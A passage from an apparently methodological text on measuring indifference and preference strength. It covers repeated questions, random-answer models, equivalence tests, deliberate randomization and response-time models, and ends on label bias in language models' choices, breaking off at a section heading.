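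If a question has two possible answers, and each person's chance of giving either one stays the same, the share who change sides between two interviews determines all the expected counts in the third. Converse's questions had five answer categories, so his correlations contain somewhat more information than these counts, but the close fit is still much weaker evidence for his two groups than it looks.

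More interviews would help. If 60 people have fixed opinions and 140 answer by coin flip, about 60 will give the same answer ten times in a row. If all 200 have a leaning and each reports it 77.4 percent of the time, only about 15 will. But ten interviews, held two years apart, would take 18 years.

Other evidence is mixed. Converse found that people who had raised a subject unprompted gave much more stable answers about it, so the wording can't be the whole problem. But Achen found only slight differences in how well people understood the questions, whereas Converse's view suggests large ones. Converse also estimated that 18 out of 20 members of Congress would take the same side after two years. He inferred this from how well their answers matched their votes, without interviewing them again, and he had worded their questions differently.

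### Finding the point where choices divide evenly

In a laboratory, researchers can put the same question to one person many times. Mosteller and Nogee did this with small bets in *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). According to The Harvard Crimson, the subjects were Harvard students and members of the National Guard. They could stake five cents on beating a given poker hand, such as four of a kind, with a roll of five dice. The students gambled with their pay of $1 an hour and kept what they won.

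*Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) explains that a person who chooses many times under identical conditions will choose the option he values more on over half the occasions, or each option half the time if he is indifferent. Mosteller and Nogee therefore repeated each offer, varied the prize across offers, and looked for the amount at which a person accepted the bet 50 percent of the time.

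For example, suppose a man has a one-in-three chance of beating the hand. He accepts the bet 10 percent of the time when the prize is 8 cents, 30 percent at 10 cents, 70 percent at 12 cents and 90 percent at 14 cents. His acceptance rate crosses one half at about 11 cents. If he is indifferent there, the bet is worth as much to him as not betting:

⅓ u(11) + ⅔ u(−5) = u(0)

where u is the utility of winning or losing that many cents. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(−5) = −1 gives u(11) = 2, so winning 11 cents matters twice as much to him as losing 5. Bets with other odds give the utilities of other prizes.

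Varying the prize is much more informative than repeating one question. A man who ignored the prize and flipped a coin would accept about half the bets whether the prize was 8 cents or 14 cents. The man in the example clearly responds to the prize, which makes it more plausible that he is indifferent at 11 cents.

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, used choice frequency to define preference and indifference. A person prefers *a* to *b* "absolutely" if she always chooses *a*, and "stochastically" if she chooses *a* more than half the time but not always. She is *stochastically indifferent* if she chooses each with probability one half. They also considered treating every change of answer as a sign of indifference, but noted that people would then probably count as indifferent to almost everything.

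Their theory applies only when the experimenter forces people to choose. Someone who can't rank two options must still pick one each time, and if she picks each half the time, she is stochastically indifferent by definition. This definition is harmless for predicting choices, but it leaves open whether she values the options equally.

### Adding random answers

A simple model shows what repetition can reveal. On each occasion a respondent answers by coin flip with probability α, the random-answer share, and otherwise answers according to the difference in value, Δ, between options x and y. She then chooses x with probability

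p = α/2 + (1 − α) · σ(Δ)

Here σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half when Δ is zero and approaches 1 when x is much better.

| Random-answer share α | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At Δ = 0 the formula becomes α/2 + (1 − α)/2, which is one half whatever α is. A careful person who is exactly indifferent and someone who never reads the question will both choose x half the time. Asking about that pair of options a million times would give a very precise estimate of p but no information about α.

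At Δ = 4, a careful respondent chooses x 98 percent of the time, and one who answers at random on 60 percent of occasions chooses it 69 percent of the time. The researcher can therefore estimate α from pairs with a clear winner. If x is so much better that σ(Δ) is almost 1, p is about 1 − α/2, so

α ≈ 2(1 − p)

The researcher must know in advance that the pair has a clear winner, because a frequency of 0.69 could also come from a respondent who never answers at random and slightly prefers x, with Δ at 0.8. A $1,100 donation and a $1,000 donation to the same food bank make a good pair, since hardly anyone could sincerely prefer the smaller one. If a donor picks the larger donation 49 times out of 50, the formula puts α at about 0.04. If she then divides her choices evenly between the food bank and the shelter, general carelessness is unlikely to be the reason, though she may still choose at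 random only when a question is difficult.

The model also assumes that careless answers favour neither option. In Mosteller and Nogee's task, a tired subject might decline bets without considering them, rather than answer at random. If he does this 40 percent of the time, he accepts half of all bets only when he accepts five-sixths of those he considers (0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5). The prize at which he accepts half the time is then one he finds clearly attractive, with Δ at about 1.6. The measured point of indifference is too high, even though his choices vary with the prize as they should.

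### How many times to ask

Ten repetitions are too few to show that someone chooses two options equally often. A respondent who chooses each option half the time in the long run has about a 66 percent chance of splitting ten choices 4–6, 5–5 or 6–4, but one who chooses the food bank 70 percent of the time still has about a 34 percent chance of doing so. If both kinds of respondent were equally common, a researcher who took such a split as a sign of even choice would be wrong about one time in three.

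The number of askings needed to detect that p is not one half, using a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power, is approximately

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

The 5 percent level means the test will wrongly report a preference in 5 percent of cases where p is one half. Power of 80 percent means the test will detect a difference of the given size in 80 percent of cases where one exists.

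| True choice frequency | Askings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 47 |
| 0.6 | 194 |
| 0.55 | 783 |

Halving the distance between p and one half roughly quadruples the number of askings needed. Random answers increase that number because they pull p towards one half. With a difference in value of Δ = 1, a careful respondent has p = 0.73, and 35 to 40 askings are enough. If 60% of answers are random (α = 0.6), the same difference gives p = 0.59, and the researcher needs well over 200 askings.

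An even split among 194 people asked once each may only mean that half of them prefer each charity. Asking each person several times can distinguish this from a group in which everyone is equally likely to choose either one. If 100 people answer ten times each, and half always choose the food bank while the other half never do, each person's food bank count will be 10 or 0. If everyone chooses it with probability 0.5, most counts will be between 3 and 7.

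### Showing that choices are nearly even

Researchers sometimes test whether p differs from one half, find no significant difference, and report indifference. This is a mistake when they have asked the question only a few times. With 20 answers, the difference is significant only if the split is 5–15 or more uneven. A respondent with p = 0.6 will give a more even split 87 percent of the time, so the test will usually miss her preference. With fewer answers, the test will miss more preferences, and researchers will wrongly report more people as indifferent.

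An *equivalence test* takes as its null hypothesis that p differs meaningfully from one half. The researcher decides beforehand how close to one half is close enough, say between 0.4 and 0.6. She then tests whether the data rule out both a frequency of 0.4 or less and one of 0.6 or more. She can do this by calculating a 90 percent confidence interval for p and checking that it lies entirely between the two limits.

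Suppose a donor chooses the food bank 10 times out of 20. The interval runs from about 0.32 to 0.68, so a strong preference remains possible despite the even split. If she chooses it 104 times out of 200, the interval is about 0.46 to 0.58, and the researcher can conclude that her choice frequency is near one half. Someone whose true frequency is exactly one half needs to be asked roughly 210 times to have an 80 percent chance of passing this test.

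Both kinds of test can give a positive result on the same data. If a donor chooses the food bank 560 times out of 1,000, her frequency differs significantly from one half and is also safely between 0.4 and 0.6. She probably has a slight preference, and whether it matters depends on what the researcher wants to know.

But passing an equivalence test shows only that choices are nearly even. A respondent with a random-answer share of 0.8 has a p between 0.4 and 0.6 for *every* pair, so she will pass however strongly she prefers the food bank. A frequency of 0.6 corresponds to a value difference Δ of 0.4 for a careful respondent, but 1.1 for one with a random-answer share of 0.6. So the researcher also needs the pairs with a clear winner, and to draw conclusions about value she should set the limits for Δ instead of p.

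### Switching on purpose

These calculations treat each answer as an independent draw, but people may vary their answers deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva tested this by telling people that a question was about to be repeated (*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, 2015; published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, 2017).

Eighty undergraduates in Los Angeles chose between two lotteries at a time, each paying according to the roll of a four-sided die. In "hard" pairs, neither lottery was clearly better. For instance, one paid 10 or 90 tokens with equal chances, and the other paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. Twenty tokens were worth $1. In the first part, each pair came up several times, far apart and without warning. Later, participants saw seven of the ten pairs three times in a row and knew in advance about the repeats. They were paid for only one randomly chosen round from these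 two parts, so they had nothing to gain from building up a mix of lotteries.

When the repetitions were far apart, 90 percent of participants changed their answer to at least one question, and 71 percent did so when they knew they were answering the same question three times. Nearly all the switching was on hard pairs. Between 39 and 51 percent of participants switched on each hard pair when the repetitions were far apart, compared with at most 6 percent on any other pair. If everyone had flipped a coin each time, 75 percent would have switched on each hard pair.

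These results show that people who answer easy questions reliably may still vary their answers to hard ones, so an α estimated from questions with a clear winner may not apply to other questions. They also show that difficulty depends on more than the size of the value difference. People find it easy to choose when one option is at least as good in every case, however small its advantage. In one easy pair, a lottery paid 17 or 18 tokens and the alternative always paid 17. The lottery paid half a token more on average, yet only 6 percent of participants switched. In one hard pair, the average payments differed by more than 7 tokens, but 39 percent switched.

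Agranov and Ortoleva also asked people why they switched. Two assistants who did not know the purpose of the study sorted their explanations. Of 52 people who switched when the questions came in a row, 41 said they had done so deliberately, 6 said they had changed their minds, and one said the options were equally good. Many of the deliberate switchers mentioned hedging or variety. One wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options".

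Participants gave these explanations at the end of the experiment, and some may be rationalisations. They had also just seen an optional coin flip in the first part, which could have given them the idea of mixing. But Agranov and Ortoleva found similar behaviour in shorter experiments without that first part. In one, 26 students at the California Institute of Technology answered a hard question three times for ten times the money, and half of them switched. In another, 42 percent of 57 students switched between $13 for each of three people and an unequal division that paid the student more.

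University applicants in Germany may do the same thing outside the laboratory. Agranov and Ortoleva describe research by Dwenger and colleagues on an admissions system that requires applicants to submit several rankings of universities at the same time, only one of which will count. A significant share of applicants submitted inconsistent rankings, even when they had no strategic reason to.

### Paying for a coin flip

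In one of the widely spaced repetitions of each question, participants could also pay one token to have the computer flip a coin between the two lotteries. In standard expected utility theory, a fair coin flip between two options is worth the average of their values, so someone who is exactly indifferent would gain nothing from the flip and should refuse to pay for it. Yet 29 percent of participants paid for it at least once, again mostly on hard pairs.

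A preference for hedging can explain this. The donor from earlier scores the food bank 70 for relief and 50 for neglect, and the shelter 50 and 70. If she is cautious and judges every option by its lower score, each charity is worth 50 to her. A coin flip between them averages 60 on both considerations, so it is worth 60, and she would give up as much as 10 points to have it. This simplifies a model that Agranov and Ortoleva use, in which a person values a lottery in several ways and goes by the lowest value.

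Such a donor can also mislead a researcher who uses the small-improvement test. If both of the food bank's scores rise by one point, to 71 and 51, a fair coin flip between the charities averages 60.5 on both scores, and any other mixture is worse on one of them. She will therefore still choose each charity half the time, like someone who can't compare the two, although she ranks every option and mixture.

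The payments don't prove that people were hedging, because someone who wanted to avoid a difficult decision might well have paid too. The fee was worth 5 cents, and participants paid it only if the computer drew that round out of 61, so the expected cost was less than a tenth of a cent. In the final questionnaire, about a tenth of the deliberate switchers mentioned wanting to delegate the decision. A larger fee would make saving effort a less likely explanation, but fewer people who like to hedge would pay it.

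*Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) used a list in which one option stayed the same and the other changed from row to row. Participants could randomise in any row, and most did so in the majority of questions, over very large ranges of values. Exact indifference can't explain this, just as it can't explain the repeated ties in Cettolin and Riedl's urn experiment. Thick indifference, incomparability and a taste for hedging all remain possible explanations.

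The number and order of someone's answers may help distinguish deliberate mixing from coin-flipping. A person who flips a coin ten times gets exactly five heads about 25 percent of the time, while someone trying to balance her answers will split them evenly much more often. She will also tend to alternate. Ten answers allow nine switches, and a coin-flipper makes 4.5 on average. If a respondent switches eight or nine times, her choices are probably not independent. If she switches only once, halfway through, she may have changed her mind.

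When a question is repeated within minutes, respondents may deliberately switch sides each time, and choosing each option equally often may then be what they intended. Converse dismissed this possibility for his own interviews, and he was surely right, since they were two years apart.

### Memory and the wish to be consistent

Memory can also make people look more decided than they are. A person who guesses at a question may remember her guess when asked again, and repeat it to save effort or to avoid seeming inconsistent. Suppose people with no opinion copy their previous answer 60 percent of the time and otherwise flip a coin. They will give the same answer twice in a row 80 percent of the time. By Converse's reasoning, 60 percent of them would appear to have fixed opinions.

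Copying also reduces how much information repeated answers give. If a respondent copies her previous answer with probability m and otherwise answers independently, n answers give about as much information about her choice frequency as n(1 − m)/(1 + m) independent ones. Detecting a frequency of 0.6 takes 194 independent answers, but with m = 0.6, 194 answers give about as much information as 48 independent ones.

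Agranov and Ortoleva found signs that people remembered their decisions. When a hard question came three times in a row, participants typically took 7 seconds to answer it the first time and 2 seconds for each repetition, about as long as they took for questions with an obvious answer. They evidently did not think the choice through again. This was also true of people who changed their answers, which suggests that many had already decided to vary them. When the repetitions were far apart, the typical times were 10, 7 and 6 seconds, so people probably thought more about each repetition.

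The drop from 90 to 71 percent who switched could reflect a wish to be consistent, but it has other possible explanations. A person's mood or attention may change over half an hour but stay the same for a few seconds. The consecutive repetitions also always came later in the session, when participants had more practice. Announcing the repetitions could instead have encouraged some people to switch, if they assumed the researchers wanted different answers.

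Earlier researchers recommended keeping repetitions far apart and not announcing them, partly for these reasons. It also helps to put unrelated questions in between and to change details that should not matter, such as the order of the options. The researcher can also vary the time between repetitions. If people repeat their earlier answers 85 percent of the time after five minutes and 65 percent after a month, the difference is probably due to memory, unless something changed their minds in the meantime. Memory effects are easier to avoid with language models because, unlike people, they can answer each repetition in a new conversation with no record of the last.

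## Response times

A person who answers a hard question in two seconds has probably not weighed the options. Timing answers is easy, because the software that runs web surveys and laboratory experiments can record when people click. Response times give researchers a second measurement, which may differ between two people who both say "equal" or who both choose each option half the time.

People generally take longer to choose between options that they value about equally. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites a 1937 study of favourite colours and notes that people even take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close. Outside the laboratory, journal editors take longer to decide on papers of borderline quality. A default answer skips the comparison, so it is usually fast and should take about as long for close options as for very different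 ones.

### The drift-diffusion model

The usual explanation for slow choices is the *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists first applied to perception. When a donor chooses between a food bank (x) and an animal shelter (y), the model describes her evidence as a running total that starts at zero. Thoughts that favour the food bank raise the total, and thoughts that favour the shelter lower it. On average it rises by v per unit of time, where v, the *drift*, is larger the more she prefers the food bank and negative if she prefers the shelter. Random noise of size s also moves it up and down. She chooses the food bank if the total reaches +a first and the shelter if it reaches −a first, where the boundary a is the amount of evidence she requires.

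Her chance of choosing the food bank is

P(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av/s²))

and her mean decision time is

T = (a/v) · tanh(av/s²)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that is close to its argument near zero and levels off at 1. The second formula follows from the first. When she stops, the total is a with probability P(x) and −a otherwise, and the average of these works out as a · tanh(av/s²). Since the total grows by v per unit of time, that average must also equal v × T. As v approaches zero, T approaches a²/s², which is the longest mean time for a given boundary.

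The table uses s = 1 and compares a careful respondent (a = 1) with one who needs only a fifth as much evidence (a = 0.2), which is one way to model satisficing.

| Drift v | Careful: chooses x | Careful: mean time | Hasty: chooses x | Hasty: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.040 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 60% | 0.039 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 69% | 0.038 |

At v = 1 the hasty respondent chooses the food bank only 60 percent of the time, so her choices look like those of a careful person who is nearly indifferent, but their response times differ. Suppose one unit of time is 5 seconds and reading and clicking, which the model leaves out, take another 3 seconds. The careful respondent then takes 8.0 seconds over a tie and 5.4 seconds when v is 2, while the hasty one takes 3.2 seconds over both. Comparing each respondent's times on close choices with her own times on easy ones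 also avoids mistaking slow readers for careful thinkers.

The choice frequency depends only on the product of a and v, so it can't show whether someone has a strong preference or requires a lot of evidence. A respondent with a = 1 and v = 2 and one with a = 2 and v = 1 both choose the food bank 98 percent of the time, but the first takes 0.48 units of time on average and the second takes 1.93. The quicker of two people doesn't always have the stronger preference, though, because they may just require less evidence.

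### Inferring how strong a preference is

Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014), in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, used a drift-diffusion model to predict choices and response times together. They found that people consistently spend too much time on choices where they are close to indifferent, even though a wrong choice there makes little difference to them. A simple intervention made participants better off.

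If people take longer to choose between options they value almost equally, a slow choice may be a sign that the person was close to indifferent. *Revealed strength of preference* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2019) gives the example of Anne and Bob, who both choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today. Anne takes 5 seconds and Bob takes 10. Bob was probably closer to indifference, so Anne is probably more patient.

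Konovalov and Krajbich tested how well this works on data from experiments in which 100 people chose whether to gamble, 41 chose between money now and money later, and 30 chose how to divide money with a stranger. They first used each person's choices to estimate when that person would be indifferent between the options. For example, if someone values $40 in 30 days at 40/(1 + 30k) dollars today, where k measures her impatience, then she is indifferent between the $40 and $25 now when k is 0.02. In every experiment, people were slowest on average when the question was closest to their point of indifference.

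Even a single response time contained some information about a person's preferences. In one version of the gambling experiment, all 61 participants first decided whether to accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Someone who minds losses 1.6 times as much as she enjoys gains would be indifferent to this gamble. Of the 44 people who declined, those who took longer tended to be less averse to losses over the whole experiment, with a rank correlation of 0.43. Response time is therefore useful for ranking a group by loss aversion, but it accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in the ranks, so it can't establish that any one person was nearly indifferent.

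With more questions, Konovalov and Krajbich could estimate preferences from response times alone. They took the slowest tenth of each person's answers, worked out what preference would make someone indifferent on each of those questions, and averaged the results. These estimates correlated at 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates from the same people's choices. Estimates from fitting one drift-diffusion model to all the response times correlated at 0.36 to 0.57. The simpler method probably did well because very slow answers occur almost only near indifference, whereas quick answers occur at any strength of preference.

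Slow choices were also less stable. In the gambling experiment with repeated questions, the median time was 2.36 seconds for choices that people later reversed and 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. In the experiment on delayed payments, the times were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. All these decisions were quick and similar to one another, and Konovalov and Krajbich caution that the method may not extend to slower, more complex ones. Complexity, the size of the stakes and practice also affect response times.

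Developers of language models can use the same inference. They train models on people's choices between two answers, and each choice shows only which answer is better. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues (2025) consider using response times to measure how much better it is. They describe such measures as often noisy and confounded, and propose a training method meant to cope with that.

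### When choices are even but times are not

Economists usually assume that a person who chooses one option over another more than half the time values it more on average. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that this assumption can be wrong if the person's tastes vary. In their example, she chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery ticket with a 1 in 20 chance of paying 20. She takes the sure payment 60 percent of the time, yet the ticket has the higher average utility because when she likes the ticket, she likes it a great deal.

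Response times can reveal such a lopsided pattern if larger differences in value lead to faster choices. The theorem in *Time Will Tell*, which a journal published in 2021, needs no assumption about how tastes vary. Let p be the share of occasions on which she chooses x, let F_x(t) be the share of her x choices that she makes within time t, and define F_y(t) likewise. She values x at least as much as y on average if

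p · F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) · F_y(t) for every time t

For any response-time cutoff, the person must have chosen x at least as often as y by then. If the person has chosen x more often by at least one cutoff, the preference for x is strict.

Suppose a donor answers the charity question 100 times, with these running totals:

| Answers given within | Food bank | Shelter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 20 | 5 |
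| 4 seconds | 35 | 20 |
| 8 seconds | 47 | 42 |
| Any time | 50 | 50 |

She chose the food bank and the shelter equally often, but the food bank was ahead until the end. Her preference was evidently stronger when she favoured the food bank than when she favoured the shelter, so she values the food bank more on average. If the two columns had matched throughout, the theorem would imply that she is indifferent. If the shelter had been ahead after 2 seconds and the food bank after 4, the theorem would not have shown which, if either, she values more.

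But the theorem assumes that each answer comes from comparing what the options are worth to the respondent at that moment. Someone who picks at random will take equally long whichever charity she picks, so a researcher applying the theorem will count her as indifferent too. The same is true of someone who always picks the first option, if the researcher swaps the order half the time. Researchers who find an even split with matching times therefore still need to check that the respondent was comparing the options.

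Response times can also help with a pair the researcher never asks about. If a donor slowly chooses a hospital over the food bank and quickly chooses it over the shelter, the food bank must be closer to the hospital in value, so she prefers the food bank to the shelter. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues credit Krajbich, Oud and Fehr with this basic idea. When her choices vary, the times to compare depend on how often she makes each choice. If she picks the hospital over the food bank 80 percent of the time, the researcher takes the 25th percentile of the times for those hospital choices, because 0.2/0.8 is 0.25. If she picks it over the shelter 90 percent of the time, the researcher takes the 11th percentile, because 0.1/0.9 is about 0.11. Equal times at these two percentiles would support her claim that the food bank and the shelter are equally good. This result assumes that her tastes vary symmetrically,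 and in 2018 Alós-Ferrer and colleagues knew of no study that had used such percentiles.

### Answers that come too fast

Survey researchers tend to treat fast answers as a bad sign. In *Speeding in Web Surveys*, Zhang and Conrad (2014) examined the answers of 5,523 members of a Dutch panel to 54 questions about politics and values. They counted an answer as *speeding* if it took less than 300 milliseconds per word of the question, so a 30-word question had a cut-off of 9 seconds. Respondents sped on 15 questions on average. Of the quarter of respondents who sped most in the first part of the questionnaire, 65 percent were also in the top quarter in the second part.

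Zhang and Conrad used the term "persistent speeders" for people who were in the top quarter both times, and checked whether they also straightlined, meaning that they gave identical answers all the way down a grid of statements. Persistent speeders did this on about 1.9 of eight grids, compared with 1.0 for everyone else. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, and was largest among people with little education, as expected from Krosnick's theory of satisficing. Some people who straightline do hold the same view of every statement, but that wouldn't explain why persistent speeders also rush through the rest of the questionnaire.

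This is good evidence that frequent speeders satisfice more, but weaker evidence that any particular fast answer comes from satisficing. Zhang and Conrad cite research in which people with settled attitudes answered faster and were less likely to give way to a counterargument. A donor who has supported the same two charities equally for ten years might need only a second to say so.

Removing everyone who speeds would also change the sample, because more than 40 percent of respondents aged 18 to 34 were persistent speeders, compared with fewer than 5 percent of those aged 65 and over. In nine online surveys, Greszki, Meyer and Schoen (2015), in *Exploring the Effects of Removing ‘Too Fast’ Responses and Respondents*, found that individuals' response behaviour varied considerably during a survey, so they looked for speeding on single pages as well as over whole questionnaires. For an even answer,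 the time on that page matters most, though a quick answer there is more suspicious if the respondent often speeds elsewhere.

### Choosing a cut-off

A cut-off based on reading speed is simple, but people read at different speeds. College students typically read with comprehension at about 200 milliseconds per word, so many could read a 30-word question in 6 seconds, answer at once, and fall below Zhang and Conrad's cut-off of 9 seconds. This did little harm in their study because they used the cut-off to compare people, not to judge single answers. A researcher who wants to delete single answers needs a lower cut-off.

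Researchers who study tests have the same problem with *rapid guessing*, when someone answers a multiple-choice question too quickly to have worked it out. One approach is to plot the response times for each question. If they cluster around 2 seconds and around 20, with few in between, the gap is a natural place for the cut-off. Another approach is to look at accuracy. Guesses among four options are right about 25 percent of the time, so if answers given in under 5 seconds are about that accurate, and accuracy then rises steadily with time, 5 seconds is a sensible cut-off.

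Preference surveys have no right answers, but a question with an obviously better option can show which response times are too short for a considered choice. If people who choose between $1,100 and $1,000 for the same food bank in under 2 seconds pick the larger sum only half the time, they are guessing. Comparing two different charities probably takes longer, so the cutoff for that question should be at least 2 seconds.

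Any response-time cut-off will also flag some considered answers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 respondents guess, and a cut-off flags 80 of them along with 5 percent of the other 900. Of the 125 flagged answers, 45 (36 percent) come from people who thought about the question. Reporting the share of even answers under several cut-offs is safer than relying on one.

### Deciding when to stop thinking

A fast choice suggests a clear preference in laboratory studies but carelessness in surveys. These interpretations seem to conflict, and Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018) offer a way to reconcile them in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*. They ask how long a person should keep thinking if every second is valuable.

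A fixed boundary, as in the simple drift-diffusion model, is the best policy only for someone who knows how much better one option is but not which one. If her evidence is still balanced after a long time, she must attribute that to noise and practically start again. A donor comparing two charities usually doesn't know how large the difference is, so when her evidence stays balanced, she can infer that the charities are about equally good and that further thought isn't worthwhile. Her best boundary therefore shrinks towards zero as time passes.

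At time t, the odds that she picks the better option are then

exp(2v · b(t)/s²)

where b(t) is the boundary at that time. With v and s both equal to 1, she picks the better option 88 percent of the time when the boundary is 1, 73 percent when it has fallen to 0.5 and 62 percent when it is 0.25. Slow choices are thus the least reliable, even though she makes them with the most evidence. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this holds on average over many decisions by one person, provided that her initial beliefs about the range of values are correct.

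The relationship can reverse between people, because those who find thinking more effortful stop sooner and make more mistakes. Fudenberg and colleagues point to puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, which faster responders get right less often. Researchers can therefore resolve the conflict by separating comparisons within a person from comparisons between people. A donor who answers one question faster than her other questions probably found it easy, but one who answers everything faster than other people may be careless.

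Response times also depend on how much people expect the options to differ in value. Fudenberg and colleagues expect someone to think longer about two houses than about two lunches, even if the difference in value is the same, because houses vary more. By the same logic, a donor who believes that respectable charities are all about equally good has little reason to deliberate, so an immediate answer of "$50 each" may reflect real indifference.

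### Hard cases

People can also recognise a tie without weighing the options. A shopper who sees two cartons of the same milk with the same date knows immediately that they are equal, although the drift-diffusion model predicts her slowest choice when the drift is zero. Her quick answer looks like a default. To find out whether it is one, the researcher has to change one carton, for example by giving it an earlier date, and see whether the answer changes.

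Practice also makes even answers faster. Someone who often faces ties may have a rule for them, such as taking the nearer option. She still has to notice the tie, but then she doesn't need to deliberate. A parent who always divides cake equally doesn't need to notice a tie, and her quick answer reflects a real preference for equal treatment.

In the opposite case, a man opens the charity question, answers the phone, and writes "$50 each" 40 seconds later without having thought about either charity. Such interruptions especially harm methods that rely on the slowest answers. Suppose a person is indifferent when a bet's prize is 11 cents, and the prizes in the experiment average 15 cents. If half of her slowest answers come from interruptions on random questions, the method will put her point of indifference at about 13 cents. Using medians and recording when people leave the page help.

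Incomparability is harder to detect, because people who can't settle a trade-off may also deliberate for a long time. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, response times did not clearly separate indifference from incomparability. Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments can't separate them either, because they represent each person's preferences on a single utility scale, which rules out options that someone can't compare.

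A small improvement to one option should make an indifferent donor choose faster, but near a tie, response times change much less than choice frequencies do. With a = s = 1, raising v from 0 to 0.2 raises the choice frequency from 50 to 60 percent but shortens the mean time by only 1.3 percent. An improvement large enough to change the time noticeably may also be large enough to decide the choice for someone who could not compare the original options.

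It is risky to infer how people reached an answer from its speed alone, because speed also depends on how easy the options are to tell apart. Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, criticise studies that call a choice intuitive because it was fast, without considering this. If most participants strongly prefer an even split to keeping all the money, they will choose the split quickly, whether or not the choice is instinctive. Offering them a much larger sum to keep could make the same choice slow.

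### Which states time can separate

The table gives the most likely response times for each explanation of an even answer. Respondents who prefer equal treatment may answer more slowly when one option improves, because they then give up more by treating the options equally.

| Explanation | Usual time | Time when one option is much better |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference after weighing | slow | faster |
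| Indifference between visibly identical options | fast | fast |
| Incomparability | slow | faster if the improvement settles the conflict |
| Not knowing | fast if she gives up, slow if she searches for a view | depends on whether she can judge the improvement |
| Satisficing | fast | about the same |
| Preference for equal treatment | fast if settled | the same or slower |
| Default answer | fast | the same |

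Response times are most useful for telling whether an even answer followed a comparison, and slow answers are more informative than fast ones. Suppose that 60 percent of people who weigh two charities and find them equal take more than 6 seconds, while only 5 percent of people who answer by default do. A slow even answer then multiplies by 12 the odds that the person weighed the charities. A fast one multiplies those odds by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42, cutting them by slightly more than half. Neither result shows whether the person is indifferent or finds the charities incomparable.

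A language model that replies with a single token does about the same amount of computation whether the options are close or very different, so the nearest equivalent of response time is the length of any reasoning it writes before answering.

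## Language models that always pick the same label

When a language model answers with a single letter, researchers can check the answer with an *order swap*, which means repeating the question with the two options switched. A model that prefers a car to $3,000 should answer "A" when the car is option A and "B" when it is option B. Some models answer "A" both times. The obvious explanation is *label bias*, a tendency to pick a particular letter or position regardless of its content. Mazeika and colleagues argue instead that these answers reflect indifference between the options.

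### "A" as a sign of indifference

In most of their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1, then swapped the two outcomes and asked ten more times. A model that answered "A" all 20 times therefore gave each outcome ten wins.

For each of two models, the researchers then randomly drew five pairs in which neither outcome clearly won. GPT-4o often leaned towards "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B", and each model tended to lean the same way on all its close pairs. Larger models had fewer close pairs, because they more often chose the same outcome in both orders. *AI Revealed Preferences*, which used tasks the models had to carry out, also found that preferences become stronger and more coherent as models become more capable.

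Mazeika and colleagues reason that a model with no preference still has to reply with one of the letters. It could alternate between them, or it could settle on one as a placeholder. They offer two pieces of evidence for the placeholder. Across many models, a utility scale predicted choices it had not been fitted to much better when they averaged the answers over both orders. They also give an example from GPT-4o:

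| Choice | GPT-4o's answers in the two orders |
|---|---|
| $1,000 or a car | the car both times |
| $3,000 or a car | "A" both times |
| $10,000 or a car | the money both times |

The example shows that GPT-4o didn't ignore the options, since it chose the money under either label once the sum was large enough. The example works like a small-improvement test with very large improvements. But it doesn't show that $3,000 and the car are worth the same to the model.

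### What label bias does to an average

Suppose a model values x more than y by Δ and has a constant bias b towards the letter "A". It then chooses x with probability σ(Δ + b) when x is option A, and σ(Δ − b) when x is option B, where σ is the same logistic function as before.

With Δ = 0.5 and b = 4, these probabilities are 0.989 and 0.029. Averaging them gives 0.51, which looks like a tie, but without the label bias the model would choose x 62 percent of the time.

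The *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), still show the preference. They turn a probability back into the number inside σ. The log-odds are 4.5 in one order and −3.5 in the other. Their average is 0.5, the true value of Δ, because the bias is added in one order and subtracted in the other, so it cancels out.

This correction works well when researchers can read the model's probabilities directly, but badly when they have only ten samples per order. The model in the example will answer "A" all 20 times in about two cases out of three, and the log-odds of a frequency of 0 or 1 are infinite. The preference shows up only in how often the model answers "B", which is about 11 times in 1,000 when x is option A and 29 times in 1,000 when y is. A researcher would need to ask about 1,000 times in each order to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the preference. Without the label bias, asking about 130 times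 in total would be enough.

If the bias is the same in both orders, averaging the frequencies gets the direction of the preference right, because the average is above one half exactly when Δ is above zero. But the average stays near one half over a wide range of Δ. With b = 4, a preference of Δ = 2 gives an average of 0.56, when an unbiased model would choose x 88 percent of the time. The exchange rates that Mazeika and colleagues calculated depend on finding where two utilities meet, which is hard when the average changes little near that point.

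The utility formula allows for random variation, but it doesn't capture the effect of order, because it describes variation with a bell curve, which has no flat stretch in the middle. At Δ = 2, a bell curve with the same total variance would predict that x wins 68 percent of the time, not 56.

### Why the better fit doesn't settle it

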